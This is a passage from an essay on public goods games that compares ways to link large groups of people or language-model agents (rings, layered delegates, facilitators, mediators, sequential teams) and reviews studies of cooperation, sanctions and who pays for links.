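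Cooperation among Llama 4 agents fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people, and was again similar on the two networks. The agents cooperated 29 per cent of the time on the grid and 31 per cent on the other network, compared with 37 and 40 per cent for people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues had picked Llama 4 for how well it matched people on the grid, so the other network is the fairer test of whether it behaves like them.

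Individual agents behaved less like people than the averages suggest. On the grid, the standard deviation of cooperation rates between players was 17 percentage points for people and 7 for agents. After defecting, people were more likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours had cooperated, whereas Llama 4 agents on the grid were less likely to. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some of the results closer to the human ones but did not remove this difference in how they responded to neighbours.

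If agents match a human average for different reasons, they may stop matching it when the group grows or the links change. This matters for anyone who wants to use agents to predict how people would behave in groups too large for a laboratory. Among people, changing the neighbours after every round lowered cooperation on both the grid, from 37 to 29 per cent, and the other network, from 40 to 32 per cent. Among agents, it lowered cooperation on the grid, from 29 to 24 per cent, but raised it on the other network, from 31 to 36 per cent.

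### Varying size and links together

Han and colleagues come closest to varying both group size and the links within the group. But their groups of 8 and 25 played for different numbers of rounds, and their game had no shared pool. On a ring, extra neighbours sit further away, so increasing each player's links from two to six also triples the reach. Chen and colleagues varied team size and the message limit in the same task, but limited messages only in teams of three. Willis and colleagues' groups of 64 had no links apart from the count of contributors that every player saw.

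Therefore, none of these studies varies group size and the number or reach of links independently in a public goods game. They can't show whether 64 agents who each talk to four others would contribute more than the 4 per cent that silent agents contributed, or whether it would matter if those four were near neighbours or scattered across the group.

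## Ways to connect a large number of agents

Suppose 1,000 agents, either people or programs, share one pool with a multiplier of 1.6. Each agent gets back 0.0016 of every token it contributes. Whoever sets up the group must decide which agents can communicate with each other, and more links mean more messages to read. Links can help when agents doubt that others will contribute, cannot see who is free riding, or do not understand how much the group gains when everyone contributes.

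### Links and steps

Linking each of 1,000 agents to every other agent takes 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 links, and every message arrives in one step. A ring needs only 1,000 links, but a message takes 500 steps to reach the agent on the opposite side.

Layers of small groups fall between these extremes. For example, 1,000 agents can form 100 groups of ten. Each group sends a delegate to one of ten second-layer groups, and each of those sends one member to a single top group. If everyone within each group is linked, the 111 groups have 45 links each, or 4,995 in total. A message between two agents in distant groups goes to the sender's delegate, up to the top group, across it, down to the recipient's delegate and then to the recipient, which takes five steps.

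| Arrangement | Links | Most steps between two agents | Most links for one agent | Mainly meant to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 499,500 | 1 | 999 | Doubt, unseen free riding |
| Ring | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | Unseen free riding |
| Groups of ten with delegates | 4,995 | 5 | 27 | Doubt, unseen free riding |
| One facilitator linked to everyone | 999 | 2 | 999 | Confusion about the gains |
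| One agent after another | 999 | 999 | 2 | Doubt about earlier agents |

With delegates, 900 of the 1,000 agents have nine links each, 90 have 18, and the ten in the top group have 27. If every agent were linked to every other, each would have 999 messages to read whenever everyone sent one. The evidence that free talk works comes from small groups, so it doesn't show that 1,000 agents could make use of so many links.

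There is better evidence that the ring serves its purpose, since being able to withhold help from neighbours kept contributions up in groups of about 39. But the ring spreads proposals poorly, because up to 499 agents in a row would have to pass one on, compared with four in the layered groups.

### One person who speaks to everyone

In *Effective community mobilization*, Alzua, Cardenas and Djebbari (2025) compared free discussion with discussion under a leader in 121 villages in Mali. They modelled their game on a sanitation programme in which an outsider opens a village meeting and then hands the discussion to a local champion. The 2,237 players met in groups averaging 18.5 people. In each round, each player had one token, which was worth 10 points to the player who kept it or 1 point to everyone in the group if it went into the common pot. So m was 0.1, and the multiplier was about 1.85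 in an average group.

Everyone first played a round without talking. One later round followed five minutes of free discussion, and another followed five minutes of discussion led by a randomly chosen villager, whom the experimenters had told that the group earns the most when everyone contributes. The order of these two rounds varied at random between villages. Players decided in private and learned the totals only at the end.

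In the silent round, 72 per cent of players contributed. Free discussion raised this by 5.6 percentage points, and discussion under a leader raised it by 8.6. Villages that started with free discussion gained another 4.3 points when they later had a leader, while those that started with a leader gained almost nothing from free discussion afterwards. By the last round, both sets of villages were 9 or 10 points above where they had begun.

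These gains are modest, though contributions started high and had little room to rise. They may also understate the effect of talking, because contributions usually fall over repeated rounds and no village played all three rounds in silence. Across both orders, contributions were only 1.9 points higher with a leader than with free discussion.

The leader's own record didn't seem to matter. Contributions rose by about 14 points under leaders who had kept their token in the silent round, and by about 7 under leaders who had contributed. Part of that difference is probably arithmetic, since one person is about 5 percentage points of a group of 18.5, and a leader who had kept the token could only raise the total if he changed his mind. The result still doesn't support the idea that a facilitator must already be a generous contributor. Papamichalis and colleagues suggest starting with socially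 central people instead, but their players were anonymous, so nobody could follow a person's example because of that person's social position.

A leader becomes more useful as the group grows, because one speaker can address 1,000 listeners in the same time as 18. It is unknown whether 1,000 strangers would respond like villagers who know each other. Alzua and colleagues also point out that everyone in their game had a reason to persuade the others to contribute, whereas some residents of a real village may oppose the programme and would make bad leaders.

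### A mediator who withholds information

A central person can also collect private reports and decide what to pass on. *Coordinating Public Good Provision by Mediated Communication* (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Park, 2021) studies this in theory, using disaster aid as the main example. After the 2005 earthquake in Pakistan, some villages received many consignments and others received none. Economists set up a website where aid organisations could report what they had sent and where, but most didn't share their information.

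In the model, two organisations each divide a budget of 1 between two areas, A and B, which have equal needs. Each may be neutral or privately favour one area. An organisation that favours A wants the other to send more money there, so it does best to pretend that it favours B. Both know this and ignore what the other says, so direct talk generally fails, however small the biases are. It can help a little if the two possible biases are of similar size and the organisations use their messages as a kind of coin toss to decide which of them funds which area.

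A mediator with no power over either organisation can do better by committing in advance to a rule about what it will reveal. If both organisations report that they are neutral, the mediator announces this and assigns each an area at random. Otherwise it names one organisation as biased, without revealing the direction of the bias or whether the other is biased too. An organisation then gains nothing by pretending to favour the opposite area. Pretending to be neutral is risky, because the mediator may assign the pretender to its favourite area and the other organisation to the area the pretender cares less about, leaving the pretender unable to shift the total in its favour.

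The mediator can bring only a small gain. For example, if the possible biases are 0.1 towards one area and 0.08 towards the other, the model's formulas imply that the mediator reduces the expected loss from misallocated money by only about 8 per cent compared with no communication. The model also rules out free riding, because the organisations must spend their whole budget. A mediator of this kind helps when members distrust what others say about their aims. That could be useful to a group of 1,000 that wants to share out tasks, but the mediator gives nobody a reason to contribute.

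### Layers of groups

The case for layers goes back to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. The last of her eight principles, as *Indigenous Sundanese Leadership* lists them, is to build responsibility in nested tiers, from the lowest level up to the whole system. *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (Ostrom, 2010) applies similar ideas to greenhouse gases. A polycentric system has many decision centres at different scales, each with considerable independence.

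Ostrom argues that people will give something up in the short term if they see a long-term benefit and trust that most others are also complying. Small units let people talk face to face and watch each other, while larger units can deal with non-contributors and local tyrants. Her evidence comes mainly from public services in the United States. Studies of policing never found a large department that provided better direct services to citizens than smaller departments in the same metropolitan area. Studies of water supply in California found that many separate agencies could work well together without a clear hierarchy. She concluded that effective government in metropolitan areas needed small and medium units as well as large ones. This supports combining units of different sizes, but police departments rely on taxes and salaried staff, so they are weak evidence about 1,000 agents who each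 decide whether to contribute.

Like the Japanese students' local groups of four, whose contributions fell, the groups of ten would lose by contributing. A group of ten gets back only 0.016 tokens for each token a member contributes, and a block of 100 agents under one member of the top group gets back 0.16. A coalition would need more than 625 agents to gain from contributing.

Ostrom argues that many global goods also bring local benefits. Insulating a house cuts the owner's heating bill, and London's congestion charge reduced carbon dioxide emissions and made buses more reliable. In the example, a group of ten would gain from its own members' contributions if each token contributed also gave every member a local benefit worth about 0.1 tokens. Where a good has no local benefits, the upper layers have to impose consequences on whole groups.

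Bodnar and Salathé calculated how far sanctions need to reach to deter free riding. Their players stand on a grid, share pools with others within a certain distance, and can fine free riders only within a second distance, which may be shorter. If everyone fines free riders, a free rider keeps the contribution but pays a fine to each punisher within reach, so free riding is unprofitable once the total fines exceed the contribution. With a contribution of 20 tokens and nine punishers within reach, each fine must be above about 2.2 tokens. Free riders can spread only below that threshold, which is why Bodnar and Salathé find that a small change in reach can determine whether the commons survives.

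The model also includes punishers who pay into a fund that fines free riders, like taxpayers who support a police force. Members pay into the fund even when there is nobody to fine, so the fund needs a longer reach to survive than individual fines do. The model has a single flat grid with no delegates, so it doesn't test nesting. It implies that local fines must be large if few people can impose them, and that a longer reach always helps.

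In *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance*, groups facing a shared risk create a local institution if enough members agree, then vote on whether it should reward or punish. This led to more cooperation than earlier designs, especially when the risk was low. Elections also have some experimental support. Papamichalis and colleagues cite work in Ugandan farmers' cooperatives, where groups contributed more when members elected a monitor with power to sanction than when the experimenters assigned one at random. But each monitor supervised only one group, with no layer above them.

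Links that bypass the layers can help or harm. *Long-distance social relationships can both undercut and promote local natural resource management* describes forests and fisheries in Tanzania where ties between distant communities spread both new ideas about management and new ways of exploiting the resource.

### One agent after another

Agents can also act in turn, each seeing what earlier agents did before choosing its own effort. *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) describes a system of this kind in which three language models work on a question in sequence. Each model after the first sees either the previous model's output or all earlier outputs, and the last model's answer counts as the team's.

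Training rewards agent i with

R_i = −cost_i + (r/n) × C − P (only if C is below B) + γ × (c_i/B) × C

where c_i is the score of the agent's own output, C is the score of the final answer, n is the number of agents, B is a pass mark and P is a penalty for failing to reach it. The first three terms make up an ordinary public goods game with a threshold. The last term, whose size depends on γ, is the addition. It pays an agent for its own quality, and pays more when the team does well.

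Liang and colleagues prove that if r, γ and P are large enough, the game has a single equilibrium, in which every agent contributes and the team passes. One condition is that r/n must exceed the highest cost of a further unit of quality for any agent. If that cost is 1, r must be above 3 for three agents and above 1,000 for 1,000 agents. In the linear game, this condition would mean an m above 1, where contributing is already in an agent's own interest. The last agent's score is also the team's, so it would make a full effort without the added term. Only agents earlier in the sequence need that term. Liang and colleagues also assume that no agent contributes zero, because a language model always produces some answer.

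The system improved results. The three models were Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without the mechanism.

| What each model saw | School maths: without | With | General knowledge: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous output only | 79 | 93 | 72 | 78 |
| All earlier outputs | 77 | 96 | 71 | 72 |

On the maths questions, Qwen alone got 92 per cent right when its prompt included worked examples. The models working in sequence therefore did worse than Qwen alone when they lacked the mechanism, and only slightly better when they had it. The comparison adds or removes the whole mechanism, so it doesn't show whether training the models on the final score alone would have worked as well.

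The order of the agents mattered more than anything else. Teams whose last agent was the smallest model got 61 to 72 per cent of the maths questions right, and all the others got 90 to 96. A sequence of 1,000 agents would likewise depend on its last few members. If each agent read all the earlier outputs, the agents would read 499,500 outputs in total, which is also the number of links in the fully linked network. If each read only the previous output, the total would be 999, but anything one agent left out would be lost to all the later ones.

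### Who pays for the links

Links cost something to run, and the agents who benefit from them may prefer others to pay. *Who Pays for a Connected Public Good?* (Angulo, 2026) models this with radio relays after an earthquake. Everyone, including people who have switched their relays off, benefits from the largest set of active relays that can still reach each other, but only active operators share the running costs. An operator will therefore pay no more than the value of the service that would be lost if he left.

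In a ring of eight relays, removing one leaves the other seven connected, so each operator will pay for one unit of service and the group can cover a bill of 8. In a line of eight, removing each relay in turn loses 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units, so the group can cover a bill of 20. Angulo proves that among connected networks of five or more members, the line can always cover the largest bill. The line also loses the most service, on average, when a random member leaves.

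The table applies his definitions to 1,000 agents, with each unit of service worth 1 to each agent. The total benefit is 1,000,000 when everyone takes part.

| Arrangement | Largest bill the agents will cover | The same, per link | Agents still connected after one leaves at random (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 250,500 | 251 | 749.5 |
| Groups of ten with delegates | 2,800 | 0.56 | 997.2 |
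| One facilitator linked to everyone | 1,998 | 2.0 | 998.0 |
| Ring | 1,000 | 1.0 | 999.0 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 1,000 | 0.002 | 999.0 |

Even agents linked in a line can raise only about a quarter of what the service is worth, because a member deciding whether to leave considers only his own loss, not the loss to others. Angulo keeps the total cost the same however many links there are. If each link had its own cost, linking every agent to every other would be by far the hardest arrangement to pay for, since the agents would cover only 0.002 per link.

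The line's advantage depends on agents knowing their position in it. If each agent can see only three steps away and will pay only for losses it can verify from there, the largest bill the line can cover falls from 250,500 to 1,006. The layered groups can still cover 2,800, because even with this limited view a delegate can see that its group would lose contact without it.

Delegates would have to pay more than the others for this to work. A member of the top group would pay up to 100, a second-layer delegate up to 10 and everyone else 1. If the group thinks it unfair to charge delegates more because they already handle the most messages, it can cover only 1,000 under any of these arrangements. Angulo also assumes that the group commits in advance to what each member will pay, regardless of who else takes part. This would be difficult if members can renegotiate after somebody leaves.

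### When all the agents share one goal

Much of this may be unnecessary for software agents. If one company runs all 1,000 agents and gives each the goal of increasing the company's total, a token put in the pool becomes 1.6 tokens for the company, while a token kept back remains 1. Each agent should then contribute, whatever the others do and however large the group is, and fines and monitoring would be wasted effort because no agent would be tempted to hold back. Liang and colleagues come close to this position when they write that they aim to coordinate language models, not to solve the public goods problem in general. Their agents have a reason to hold back only because each agent's reward subtracts its own costs.

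Such agents still have to coordinate, since two of them may do the same task while nobody does another. A random assignment of areas, like the mediator's, would be more useful here than a sanction, and links that spread information would still be useful. Coordination problems can reduce contributions even among people who have a reason to free ride. In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment*, groups of four could adjust their contributions at any moment during ten minutes, but this helped less than it had in simpler dilemmas, apparently because they failed to coordinate. When they could also communicate freely, the median player contributed everything.

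The objection fails when agents act for different users. If two users each own 500 of the 1,000 agents, each token an agent contributes returns 0.8 tokens to its user, so each user does better if their own agents hold back. With ten equal users the return is 0.16, and with 1,000 it is 0.0016. The temptation to hold back thus depends on the number of users, not the number of agents. In the simulation where users copied whichever assistants earned the most, contributions in groups of 64 fell to 4 per cent.

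Links between one user's agents mainly have to carry plans and results. Links between different users' agents also have to show who contributed, and any sanction must fall on the user, because an agent that loses tokens loses nothing of its own. If ten users had one delegate each, connecting every pair of delegates would take only 45 links, however many agents each user ran.
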